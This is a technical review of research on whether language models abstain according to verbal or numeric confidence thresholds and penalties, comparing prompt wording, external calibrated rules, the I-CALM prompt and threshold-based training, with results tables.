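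One of their examples shows how this can happen. The facts imply that Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone, so he can't be an iPhone. GPT-5.4 nano missed the second half. It reasoned that nothing in the facts forces Jack to be an iPhone, and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues say that the reasoning reached the right answer, "False", and that the model then failed to give it. But the reasoning only failed to prove that Jack is an iPhone and didn't disprove it, so "Uncertain" was the correct conclusion to draw. When "True" and "False" are the only options, the same incomplete reasoning probably leads to "False", which happens to be right.

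The researchers also used a separate model to classify which conclusion the reasoning on the abandoned puzzles supported. It labelled 41% of cases as supporting the right answer and 37% as supporting the opposite answer, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives little support to their view that the reasoning usually favours the right answer until the model switches to "Unknown" at the end.

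Someone who can't recall the year of a treaty is in a different position, because the question has an answer and only their knowledge is missing. The logic results therefore don't carry over directly to "say you don't know if you are unsure". The effect may also be smaller in larger models, since abstention fell with size among the instruction-trained Gemma models that Ling and colleagues tested. (They also warn that a partner company hosted the main three models, which performed very differently from the public versions.)

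Moon's experiment is closer to the case developers care about because it uses factual questions without answer options. The offer of "I don't know" alone had a large effect there too. On multiple-choice questions, an option to abstain seems to have a much smaller effect without an instruction. With the standard prompt in Abstain-QA, models chose that option on at most 14% of the MMLU questions, though it was correct for half of them.

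### "Unsure" with the offer held fixed

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, come closest to testing the word "unsure" separately from the offer. They took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options, removed the right option and let the model reply ABSTAIN, which was now always the best reply. Every prompt allowed ABSTAIN and gave the same scores: 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Only the instruction about when to abstain changed:

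- The scoring instruction said that ABSTAIN was allowed and told the model to maximize its expected score.
- The uncertainty instruction said "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN".
- The instruction that named the problem said "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN".

The table shows how often each model picked a wrong option. It includes only questions that the model answered correctly three times out of three when the right option was present, so few of these errors are due to not knowing the mathematics.

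| Model | Scoring only | "Unsure" | "None … is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

The word "unsure" lowered the average error rate across the six models only from 36% to 35%, and three models made more errors with it. Naming the problem lowered the average to 21% and reduced errors in every model.

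This doesn't show that "unsure" has no effect in general. A model that has worked out the answer and can't find it among the options isn't unsure of the mathematics, so the condition arguably doesn't apply. GPT-5 mini chose wrong options in this situation even with the instruction that named the problem. In one example, it correctly calculated a sum as about 1.582, saw that the closest remaining option was 1.618 and chose it. In another, it correctly found that the answer was 3, noted that 3 was missing and decided that "the intended answer must be 6". The model seems to have assumed that a multiple-choice question must have a right option, and a warning about low confidence doesn't address that assumption. Larger models made the same error with the instruction that named the problem: GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%.

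For most models, the size of the penalty made even less difference than the word "unsure". Raising the penalty from half a point to two points, with the third instruction in place, changed each model's error rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. But this was a mild test, because a right answer earned 4 points, so the confidence a model needed to break even by answering rose only from 11% to 33%. A model that was sure an option was right, or sure that none was, should have behaved the same way whatever the penalty.

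### When the option gives the reason

If naming the problem in an instruction helps, naming it in the option itself might help too. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested this with five small models that answer questions about images. They added artificial fog to photographs and asked what object was inside a red box, with four possible answers. In one version the fifth option was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and in another it was "I don't know". These are the results with a simulated visibility of 7.8 meters, where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

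| Model | Right when it had to answer | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 38% | 85% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 31% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41% | 95% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 36% | 92% | 91% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 28% | 100% | 99% |

The wording mattered a lot for Qwen3-VL 2B, somewhat for two other models and hardly at all for the last two. Every model except SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" on at most 4% of clear photographs, so the phrase alone rarely made them abstain. SmolVLM2 chose it on 96% of the clear photographs, although it could identify 85% of the objects. It chose "I don't know" on 48% of the clear photographs.

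An option that models use more often also makes them withhold more right answers. In lighter fog (15.6 meters of visibility), Qwen3-VL 2B chose "too unclear" for 44% of the photographs and "I don't know" for 19%. When it had to answer, it was wrong on 26%. If offering "too unclear" didn't change its underlying answers, at least 18 of those 44 percentage points were photographs it would have answered correctly.

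Fauzan and Surya also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a dog. The models often used the option to abstain on multiple-choice questions but hardly ever on yes-or-no ones, the reverse of what Ling and colleagues found. At 7.8 meters, every model except SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" on at most 10% of the yes-or-no questions, and "I don't know" on almost none. In the thickest fog they answered "No" to nearly everything, with very high confidence. When the image shows only gray, the absence of a visible dog can lead a model to answer "No", much as failing to find a proof can lead it to answer "Unknown". So how often models use an offer to abstain depends partly on whether another answer seems to fit when they have found nothing.

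## Do models follow a threshold given as a number or a penalty?

A numeric threshold doesn't require a model to interpret a word like "unsure", so experiments with numbers test whether models can manage the remaining steps.

In the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues proposed that benchmarks state the threshold in the prompt. Their 2026 *Nature* article included a case study of the idea. According to Moon's summary, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that never answers.

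The meaning of that low score follows from the scoring rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. If a model answers a share q of the questions and a share a of its answers are right, its average score is

$$qa+(1-q)t = t+q(a-t).$$

A model that never answers scores t, the threshold. A model that does answer scores below t exactly when the share of its answers that are right is below t. At a threshold of 0.75, more than a quarter of the answers each frontier model gave were wrong, so each scored lower than it would have by never answering.

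A model can follow a confidence threshold perfectly and still answer too often if it is overconfident. If it is 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it should give those answers at any threshold below 95%. To find out whether a model follows the threshold, researchers have to compare its decisions with a measure of its confidence.

### GPT-4o at eleven thresholds

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* makes this comparison by reusing the 1,000 four-option questions from its "better to be safe than sorry" experiment with stated thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The researchers told each model to silently rate its chance of being right. If the rating was above the threshold, the model had to output the number of its answer. Otherwise it had to output 5, the option to ask an all-knowing model for advice.

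GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold affected its decisions about as strongly as its own confidence did. But it switched from answering to abstaining at a threshold far from the correct one. When GPT-4o is 80% confident in an answer, it should give that answer at any threshold below 80%. On the fitted curve, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

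The published fit allows the same calculation for other levels of confidence. With T for the stated threshold and c for the confidence at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain, both in percent, it is roughly

$$T = 1.80c-97.6.$$

Solving for c gives the effective threshold for each instruction.

| Stated threshold | Effective threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 82% |
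| 75% | 96% |

GPT-4o would abstain more often than not, even when completely confident, if the stated threshold were above about 82%. Its effective threshold rises by only 0.56 points for each point added to the stated one. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study adjusted by almost the same fraction, raising their thresholds by 23 points when the payoffs justified a rise of 41. So people can also adjust too little, though these students started much closer to the right level.

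The excess caution is easiest to see at low thresholds. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so a model following the rule would have answered every question. The wording may partly explain this, since asking an all-knowing model for advice had no stated penalty and is a more attractive option than simply giving up. GPT-4o also could not write down its confidence before deciding, because the researchers allowed it only three tokens of output.

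The change from answering to abstaining was also gradual. For answers with 80% confidence, the fitted curve gives an abstention rate of 30% at a threshold of 20% and 75% at a threshold of 80%. Raising the threshold by ten points increased GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it still answered by only about one point.

For the same 80% confidence, *Causal Evidence* puts the break-even threshold at 53.5% for Gemma 3 27B and 75.7% for DeepSeek's model, and describes DeepSeek as close to ideal. These figures appear to leave out the part of the fit that depends on question difficulty, which is equivalent to assuming that GPT-4o never answers the questions correctly. Using the average difficulty instead gives about 62% for Gemma and 96% for DeepSeek, which would make DeepSeek too willing to answer. The correction is small for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's abstention rate also rises only slowly as its confidence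 falls. On a question of average difficulty with a threshold of 50%, it would abstain on 19% of answers with 90% confidence and on only 54% of those with 30% confidence.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Other researchers state a penalty and leave the model to work out the threshold. Wang and colleagues gave ten models 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducted between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, so the best confidence threshold for answering ranged from 9% to 99%. The questions were school mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

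Abstention rates barely changed on any of the three sets. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model had a negative average score when the penalty was 10 or more, although never answering would have scored zero. The next table shows how often six of the models' decisions to answer or abstain fitted their stated confidence at those penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fitted it |
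|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% |

GPT-5 nano is the clearest failure. When a wrong answer lost at least ten times as many points as a right one earned, it put its chance of being right at about one half on average but usually answered anyway, which overconfidence can't explain. The Gemini and Qwen models probably look better only because their stated confidence was more often above the threshold, where answering was the consistent choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency in the table, but it lost more points than GPT-5 mini did. An external rule that withheld answers based on stated confidence would have recovered much of the loss for all ten models.

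One line in Wang and colleagues' prompt may have discouraged abstaining: "Provide your best answer in your own words and state your confidence level". In the basic version, the word ABSTAIN appears only in the list of scores. The prompt could reasonably be read as a request for an answer, whatever the penalty.

Wang and colleagues also told models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they were "not confident enough", while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. This made almost no difference, although the phrase is a verbal threshold much like the ones developers use. But the prompt still included the request for a best answer, and they used only 128 questions per penalty from two of the three sets.

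*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found a stronger response. The researchers used four-option questions and varied both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, with 0 points for refusing. If a right answer earns G points and a wrong one costs L, answering pays when

$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | 89% |
| +1 | −4 | 80% |
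| +4 | −1 | 20% |
| +8 | −1 | 11% |

In the last two rows the threshold is below 25%, so even a model that knows nothing should guess. Moon reports that frontier models refused more as the penalty grew but didn't make the choices that would have maximized their scores. They did better when the researchers presented the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. The models were apparently better at carrying out the separate steps than at combining them.

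The wording differs from Wang and colleagues' in ways that should make models more likely to refuse. The researchers told the models to score as high as possible and listed refusing as one of two numbered choices, with its own letter. These differences may affect how often models refuse more than the size of any penalty does.

### Whether abstaining pays, and how much

Zong and colleagues also varied the points for saying "I don't know". With 1 point for a right answer, a penalty of L for a wrong one and r points for abstaining, answering pays when p − (1−p)L > r, or

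$$p>\frac{L+r}{1+L}.$$

The table gives GPT-5 mini's coverage on PopQA, using their prompts without the list of principles.

| Points for "I don't know" | Best threshold, no penalty | Coverage | Best threshold, penalty of 1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 0 | 88% | 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 77% | 0.6 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 76% | 0.7 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 73.5% | 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 74% | 0.9 | 65% |

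Mentioning a reward of 0.2 for abstaining lowered coverage by 11 points without a penalty and by 16 with one. Raising the reward to 0.8 lowered it by only another 3 or 4 points. Zong and colleagues correctly conclude that models are far more sensitive to this reward than to the other payoffs, but within this range nearly all of the effect comes from mentioning any reward at all, as Moon also suspects. GPT-4o mini responded even less to the amount. With a penalty of 1, its coverage went from 62% to 61% as the reward rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

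Multiplying all the points by the same number leaves the best threshold unchanged, so it shouldn't affect coverage. Zong and colleagues tried this on the scheme with a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4. GPT-5 mini's coverage was 69% with the original points, 64% with points ten times as large, 68% with points a hundred times as large and 66.5% with points a thousand times as large. The largest change, 5 percentage points, was slightly more than the change from raising the best threshold from 0.6 to 0.9.

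Under extreme payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered far more often than it would have if it had calculated the expected score. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. GPT-5 mini still answered 69% of the questions, and 42.5% of those answers were wrong. With 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer, a model should abstain even when it is certain. GPT-5 mini abstained much more in this case, but it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

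All of these prompts also contain the sentence that begins "If you truly don't know". If GPT-5 mini mainly followed that sentence, the number of points would matter little even if the model could do the arithmetic. Zong and colleagues didn't test the points without that sentence, so their results can't show whether the model ignores the number of points in general or only when the sentence is present.

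### Telling the model its chance of being right

In the experiments so far, a model could fail to follow the instruction because it lacked an accurate estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. Moon's supplied-probability test is meant to rule out that cause. It shows a model its own answer, states the chance that the answer is correct, and asks whether to give it or abstain under a stated threshold.

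Moon used chances of 20%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95%. For the four chances from 60% to 85%, a model following the rule should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. For the other three, the right decision is the same at both thresholds. Moon calculates how much the probability of answering falls between the two thresholds for the first four chances, then subtracts the fall for the other three. This removes the effect of any general reluctance to answer that a higher threshold might cause. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. A model with its effective thresholds in the right places could still score as low as 0.22 if its decisions changed only gradually.

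The 12 versions of small open models averaged 0.037 on 50 questions. They barely used the threshold, even though they had both numbers they needed.

The models did better when Moon asked about the percentages alone, without the question and answer. The average rose to 0.18, and the versions of Tulu 3 went from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. These models can compare a chance with a threshold to some extent, but mostly don't when it is the chance that their own answer is correct. For Tulu 3, this may be because it relied partly on its own P(True) instead of the stated chance. But OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated chance and still hardly responded to the threshold. Moon thinks this is consistent with a failure to apply the threshold but says the test can't rule out other causes.

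Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question and answer present, though on only 20 questions. But in Moon's main experiment, where they had to judge their own answers without being given a probability, a higher threshold barely made them abstain more often. Evidently, a model that can apply a threshold to a stated probability may not apply it to its own confidence.

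Moon found other signs of this in the 12 main versions. When he stated the rule without the line offering "I abstain", the models sometimes made decisions that no fixed confidence could justify, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of the questions on average and on 40% for the worst version. Random word choice isn't the cause, because the models always chose their most probable next token, but a higher threshold in the prompt might have changed a model's confidence. The models also answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

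### Why the results disagree

| Source | Models | Questions | Rule in the prompt | Abstention as the rule got stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models | Short factual | Threshold and points | Rose |
| *Causal Evidence* | GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen 80B, Gemma 27B | Four options | Threshold | Rose, for Gemma with a selected prompt |
| *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* | Frontier models | Four options | Points | Rose |
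| Wang and colleagues | Ten models of various sizes | Mathematics, science, expert exam | Points | Nearly flat |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Short factual | Points | Rose slightly |
| Moon | Small open models | Short factual | Threshold and points | Flat or fell |

Model size may be the reason, and one comparison supports this. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording and also tested it on short factual questions chosen to allow a comparison with their models. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four of his released models scored lower than they would have by never answering, as the frontier models had. But none of the four abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. Because the wording was the same, this difference from the frontier models probably comes from the models themselves, though Moon used only 200 of these questions and could have missed a small effect. In his supplied-probability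 test, the larger model in each of three families also responded more to the threshold.

Model size alone can't explain which models respond to a stated threshold or penalty. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, both much larger than Gemma 3 27B, barely responded to penalties. Yet in *Causal Evidence*, an earlier DeepSeek version abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The two tests differ in nearly every other way too, so the cause could be the model version, the questions or how the prompt presents the rule.

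The question format may partly explain this. When a question has four numbered answers and abstaining is the fifth option, the model abstains the same way it answers, by picking an option. When a model has just written out a solution to a mathematics problem, it has to withhold an answer it has already produced. That seems harder, but nobody appears to have tested the same model with the same thresholds in both formats.

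With a penalty, the model also has to calculate the threshold itself. For example, "−10 for an incorrect answer" means it needs a 91% chance of being right. This extra step could explain the flat results of Wang and colleagues, who didn't test a version that stated the threshold. It can't explain Moon's flat results, because his prompts did state it. Models did respond to penalties in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, where they could reason before choosing.

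The choice of prompt makes all of these comparisons uncertain. Gemma showed no statistically significant response to the threshold with the prompt that worked on GPT-4o. With a paraphrase that the researchers picked from 20, it responded more sharply than GPT-4o did. The two prompts mean almost the same thing, but the first uses "if you are more than T % confident" and the second uses "should your confidence be above" followed by the threshold.

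This weakens the null results, since Wang and colleagues used two closely related prompts and Moon varied the threshold under one basic wording. It also weakens the positive result for Gemma, which depended on a favorable wording. The evidence does support the limited conclusion that some larger models move in the right direction under some wordings, but by amounts that don't match the number. Most of the models named here are small or at least a year old, so the evidence may understate what the best current models do.

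### If numbers fail, must words fail too?

It is tempting to settle the question about "unsure" and "slightly unsure" with these results. The argument has two premises:

1. To follow a verbal threshold, a model must turn the phrase into a level of confidence and then do everything that a numeric threshold requires.
2. Models can't reliably do what a numeric threshold requires.

If both are true, a verbal threshold can't be reliable either, because it adds a step to a process that already fails.

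The second premise holds for the small models Moon tested but is too strong for the larger ones. GPT-4o's effective threshold rose by more than 40 points as the stated threshold went from 0% to 75%. If switching between two phrases had a similar effect, the choice would be useful to a developer, even though neither phrase would set exactly the intended threshold.

A model that can't turn a penalty into a threshold may still be able to follow an instruction that uses "unsure", which doesn't require that calculation. But if a model can estimate its confidence and doesn't use the estimate when it decides whether to answer, it should have trouble with both words and numbers. The results for Tulu 3 with and without a question, and the improvement in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* when the researchers split up the task, suggest that this second problem is real. These results are the best evidence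 for doubting that uncertainty words reliably change when models abstain.

A different objection to the first premise is that a model may not need to turn a phrase into a level of confidence. Human writing is full of advice such as "if you're not sure, ask", but contains very few instructions to abstain when the probability of being correct is below 0.75. A model could learn from the familiar phrases how people behave when they are unsure, and imitate that without estimating a probability. It might then respond better to words than to numbers.

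Some evidence suggests that verbal instructions can increase abstention more than numeric thresholds or rewards do. Gemma abstained on 27% of the questions when told that it was better to be safe than sorry. With the original numeric prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the same questions until the threshold reached 80%. In Moon's experiment, plain permission to say "I don't know" produced more abstention than any of the threshold rules that lacked the "I abstain" line. When Zong and colleagues added points for abstaining to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's prompt, coverage fell only from 85% to 84%, but adding their principles about humility and evidence lowered it to 71%. The selectivity score rose from 0.22 to 0.38 with the principles, so most of the extra abstentions replaced answers that would have been wrong.

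All of these comparisons are confounded. The verbal prompt for Gemma also warned that some questions might have no correct option, and Moon's permission to abstain specified a reply that several of his threshold rules left out. There is also contrary evidence, since the "not confident enough" sentence had no effect on Wang and colleagues' models. People may do better with numbers, since mock jurors in Kagehiro's studies responded to standards of proof when the definition gave a probability but not when it used only words.

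More importantly, the objection shows only that words can change how often a model abstains. For a graded threshold, "slightly unsure" must also produce a different amount of abstention from "unsure". A model that has learned to decline when it sees talk of doubt might respond to both phrases in the same way. GPT-5 mini did something similar with points, where the presence of a reward mattered much more than its size. Whether models treat degrees of doubt this way is untested.

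So the failure of numeric thresholds is a reason to doubt verbal ones, especially in small models, but it doesn't prove that verbal ones fail too. A model that follows numbers could still misread a phrase. A direct test would ask one model the same questions under several graded phrases and several numeric thresholds, offer "I don't know" in the same way in every prompt, and compare the effective thresholds. No one appears to have published such a test.

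## How can abstention be made to follow a chosen threshold?

Many language models can't reliably compare their own confidence with a threshold, but ordinary software can do it without error. A developer can get an answer and a confidence score from the model, then have a program show the answer only if the score meets the threshold. The developer could instead write a better prompt or train the model to make the decision itself.

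### A rule outside the model

Moon tested an external rule on the same small open models that had barely responded to thresholds in the prompt. It has four steps:

1. Ask the question, tell the model never to abstain, and keep its answer.
2. Ask the model whether that answer is correct, and record P(True).
3. Use questions with known answers to convert P(True) into a chance of being right.
4. Show the answer only if that chance is above the threshold.

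The conversion fits a curve that never falls as P(True) rises. If answers with a P(True) of 0.95 turn out to be right 60% of the time, the program treats 0.95 as 0.6. Without this step, when the rule used raw P(True) and a threshold of 0.75, it scored 0.65, which is worse than the 0.75 it would have scored by never answering.

The table compares the rule with the prompt that states the threshold and adds the "I abstain" line. The gain is the average score minus the score a model would get by never answering.

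| Threshold | Answered, rule | Answered, prompt | Right among answers, rule | Right among answers, prompt | Gain, rule | Gain, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 7% | 71% | 82% | +0.092 | +0.025 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 9% | 82% | 84% | +0.012 | +0.008 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 8% | 89% | 81% | +0.001 | −0.005 |

Each question keeps the same confidence score whatever the threshold, so a stricter threshold can never make the rule answer more questions, but the rule can still perform poorly. Its clear advantage over the prompt at 0.5 probably comes from answering more questions, since P(True) was not clearly better than the prompt at choosing which ones to answer. At 0.75, the difference between the rule and the prompt is too small to be sure of. Perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have gained 0.119 there, ten times as much as the rule did, so the main limit is the confidence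 score.

These results also depend on the calibration questions coming from the same source as the test questions. When Moon calibrated the rule on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and used it on PopQA, the rule answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. It scored 0.071 lower than the "I abstain" prompt, and lower than never answering. Presumably, an answer with a given P(True) is less likely to be right on PopQA's obscure questions than on TriviaQA. When Moon calibrated the rule on PopQA and used it on TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

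The number of labelled questions matters too. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, calibrating on 100 questions scored slightly worse than never answering, and calibrating on 200 scored slightly better. Using all 2,540 improved the score only a little more.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score that ranks errors well doesn't by itself guarantee the error rate of the answers it selects. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that at most 10% of the displayed answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, 25 answers in a row would all be right with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. That is above the 5% the developer allows, so the developer would need 29 correct answers in a row. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026)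 reports the same limit and describes fewer than 50 labelled examples as too few.

A simpler rule uses the model's stated confidence without conversion. Wang and colleagues applied the best threshold for each penalty to their ten models' stated confidence. These are some of the results on the very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, where never answering scores zero. The scores are scaled to be comparable across penalties.

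| Model | Score with its own decisions | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The rule improved all ten models' scores by between 0.31 and 0.69, but every score stayed below zero. The rule can't filter out a wrong answer that the model gives with 99% confidence, which is why Moon's conversion step matters.

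Training a better judge of the answers can help more than adjusting P(True). In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They then trained a small set of extra weights to predict whether an answer to a question was right, and calibrated the predictions on 500 other questions. Across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the model answered 31% of new TriviaQA questions with this judge, compared with 20% under a rule based on calibrated P(True), and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23%. On NQ-Open, the trained judge also scored higher than the P(True) rule, but lower than abstaining on every question.

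For multiple-choice questions, an external rule can work without a confidence score. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ask a model each question twice, adding an "I don't know" option the second time, and withhold the answer if the model's choice changes. With four small models, this cut wrong answers from about 40 to 20 per 100 questions, but also withheld about 9 right ones. The models seldom picked "I don't know", and most changes were to another answer. The method has no adjustable threshold, so a developer can't make it stricter.

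### A fuller prompt

An external rule needs a program between the model and the reader, and usually labelled questions too. Zong and colleagues designed a prompt, I-CALM, that needs neither. They based it on three things a person might consider before stating a fact: whether they know enough, what happens if they are wrong, and whether they should present the claim as true. The confidence request, the points (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know") and the principles each address one of these.

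The five principles are to tell the truth, treat topics with respect and humility, assume nothing without evidence, take responsibility for one's words, and value reason and clarity. They draw on the philosophical view that one should assert only what one knows. Earlier prompts had used payoffs or confidence ratings, but Zong and colleagues believe that nobody had tested such principles for this purpose.

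Removing any one part makes GPT-5 mini's abstentions less selective, and leaving out the confidence request also cuts the model's coverage by more than half. When Zong and colleagues tested the principles individually, none worked as well as the full set.

They also built the prompt in stages, first adding the reward for abstaining and then the principles. In all 15 combinations of model and question set, each addition increased the share of would-be errors that the model withheld. In 14 of the 15, the answers the model did give also contained a smaller share of errors with the full prompt than with neither addition, and the other was a tie. The effect was strongest on PopQA.

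I-CALM isn't clearly better than an external cutoff on stated confidence, though. With the same number of PopQA questions answered, the two compare like this:

| Model | Wrong answers, cutoff | Wrong answers, I-CALM | Selectivity score, cutoff | Selectivity score, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32% | 35.5% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33% | 32% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 51.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

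Zong and colleagues report that the selectivity score improved by 28.7% on average. That figure is the mean of three percentage changes, and most of it comes from Llama's 78% increase.

The I-CALM prompt also doesn't make models follow the threshold that its payoffs imply. With those points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.7, so more than 70% of its answers should be right. The prompt produced 64.5% for GPT-5 mini, 67.8% for Gemini and 48.5% for Llama. All three would have earned more points by always saying "I don't know". GPT-5 mini averages 0.34 points per question with the full prompt, compared with 0.40 for never answering and 0.45 with the plain "truly don't know" sentence. I-CALM can improve which questions a model declines, but a developer can't rely on it to enforce a particular threshold, because changing the number of points has little effect.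 Zong and colleagues also describe how to apply an external rule to the confidence ratings that the prompt produces, which would give a developer more control.

### Training on thresholds

A developer who can change a model's weights may be able to train it to follow thresholds in a prompt. Moon tried this with OLMo 3 7B and 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Some training examples had a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 in the prompt. For these, the correct response was the model's own answer if its converted P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. Other examples had no threshold or forbade abstaining, and the correct response was always an answer.

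Moon then tested thresholds that weren't in the model's training data. The model answered 17% of questions at 0.3 but 31% at 0.5, although lowering the threshold should never reduce the share answered. It answered 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and none at 0.9. The training data may partly explain these results, because only 3.3% of the examples at 0.9 called for an answer. The model could do well on those examples by treating "0.9" as an instruction to abstain.

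The model's learned behavior also depended on the prompt's wording. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised its coverage at the 0.75 threshold from 1% to over 93%. A developer who tested only the original wording would have thought the model extremely cautious.

Training on four thresholds, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never switched from abstaining to answering as the threshold rose. At thresholds it hadn't been trained on, it scored better than never answering at 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75. It failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions at those thresholds didn't match the external rule closely enough. The request for brevity still made it answer 93% of the questions. This was a single training run with 50% more examples, so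 the improvement may not come only from the extra thresholds.

Most other attempts use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) put a random threshold t in each prompt and scored responses with the matching penalty, t/(1−t). The model abstained at almost the same rate whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even when t was zero.

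They had more success by training the model to state its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards. If the model states confidence p, it earns 2p − p² points for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. When its true chance of being right is q, its expected score is

$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2 = 2pq-p^2,$$

which is highest when p = q. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance. On very hard mathematics problems, this raised the AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter model's confidence from 0.72 to 0.90. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.56 to 0.70 even though the training used only mathematics. But the model was right on only 6% of the SimpleQA questions, and its calibration error was still 46 points, so a developer would have to recalibrate its confidence before applying a threshold there.

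### One model per threshold, or one for all

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained a separate model for each penalty. On competition mathematics, the model trained without a penalty almost never abstained, and 11.4% of its responses were wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34% of the problems and answered 2.75% incorrectly. It was right on 96% of the problems it answered, above the 91% threshold that this penalty implies.

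A developer can also use these models in sequence by asking the most cautious one first and moving to the next only if it abstains. With all five, the sequence got 90% of the problems right using 1.6 queries on average. Leaving out the model trained without a penalty lowered the share of problems it got right to 88.5% but also reduced wrong answers from 10% to 7%.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained one model with the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the penalty increased, compared with 34 across the separate models.

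Training separate models doesn't always give fine control either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes models trained with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a reward r for abstaining, with r set differently for each model. Under this scoring, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Coverage dropped sharply when r rose from −1 to −0.9, which moves this threshold only from 0 to 5%, then stayed within a narrow range as r rose to 0, which moves the threshold to 50%. Training can also make a model abstain on everything, as happened on logic puzzles to Mohamadi and colleagues' model with a penalty of 20. Moon cites *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) as evidence that this kind of collapse is a general risk.

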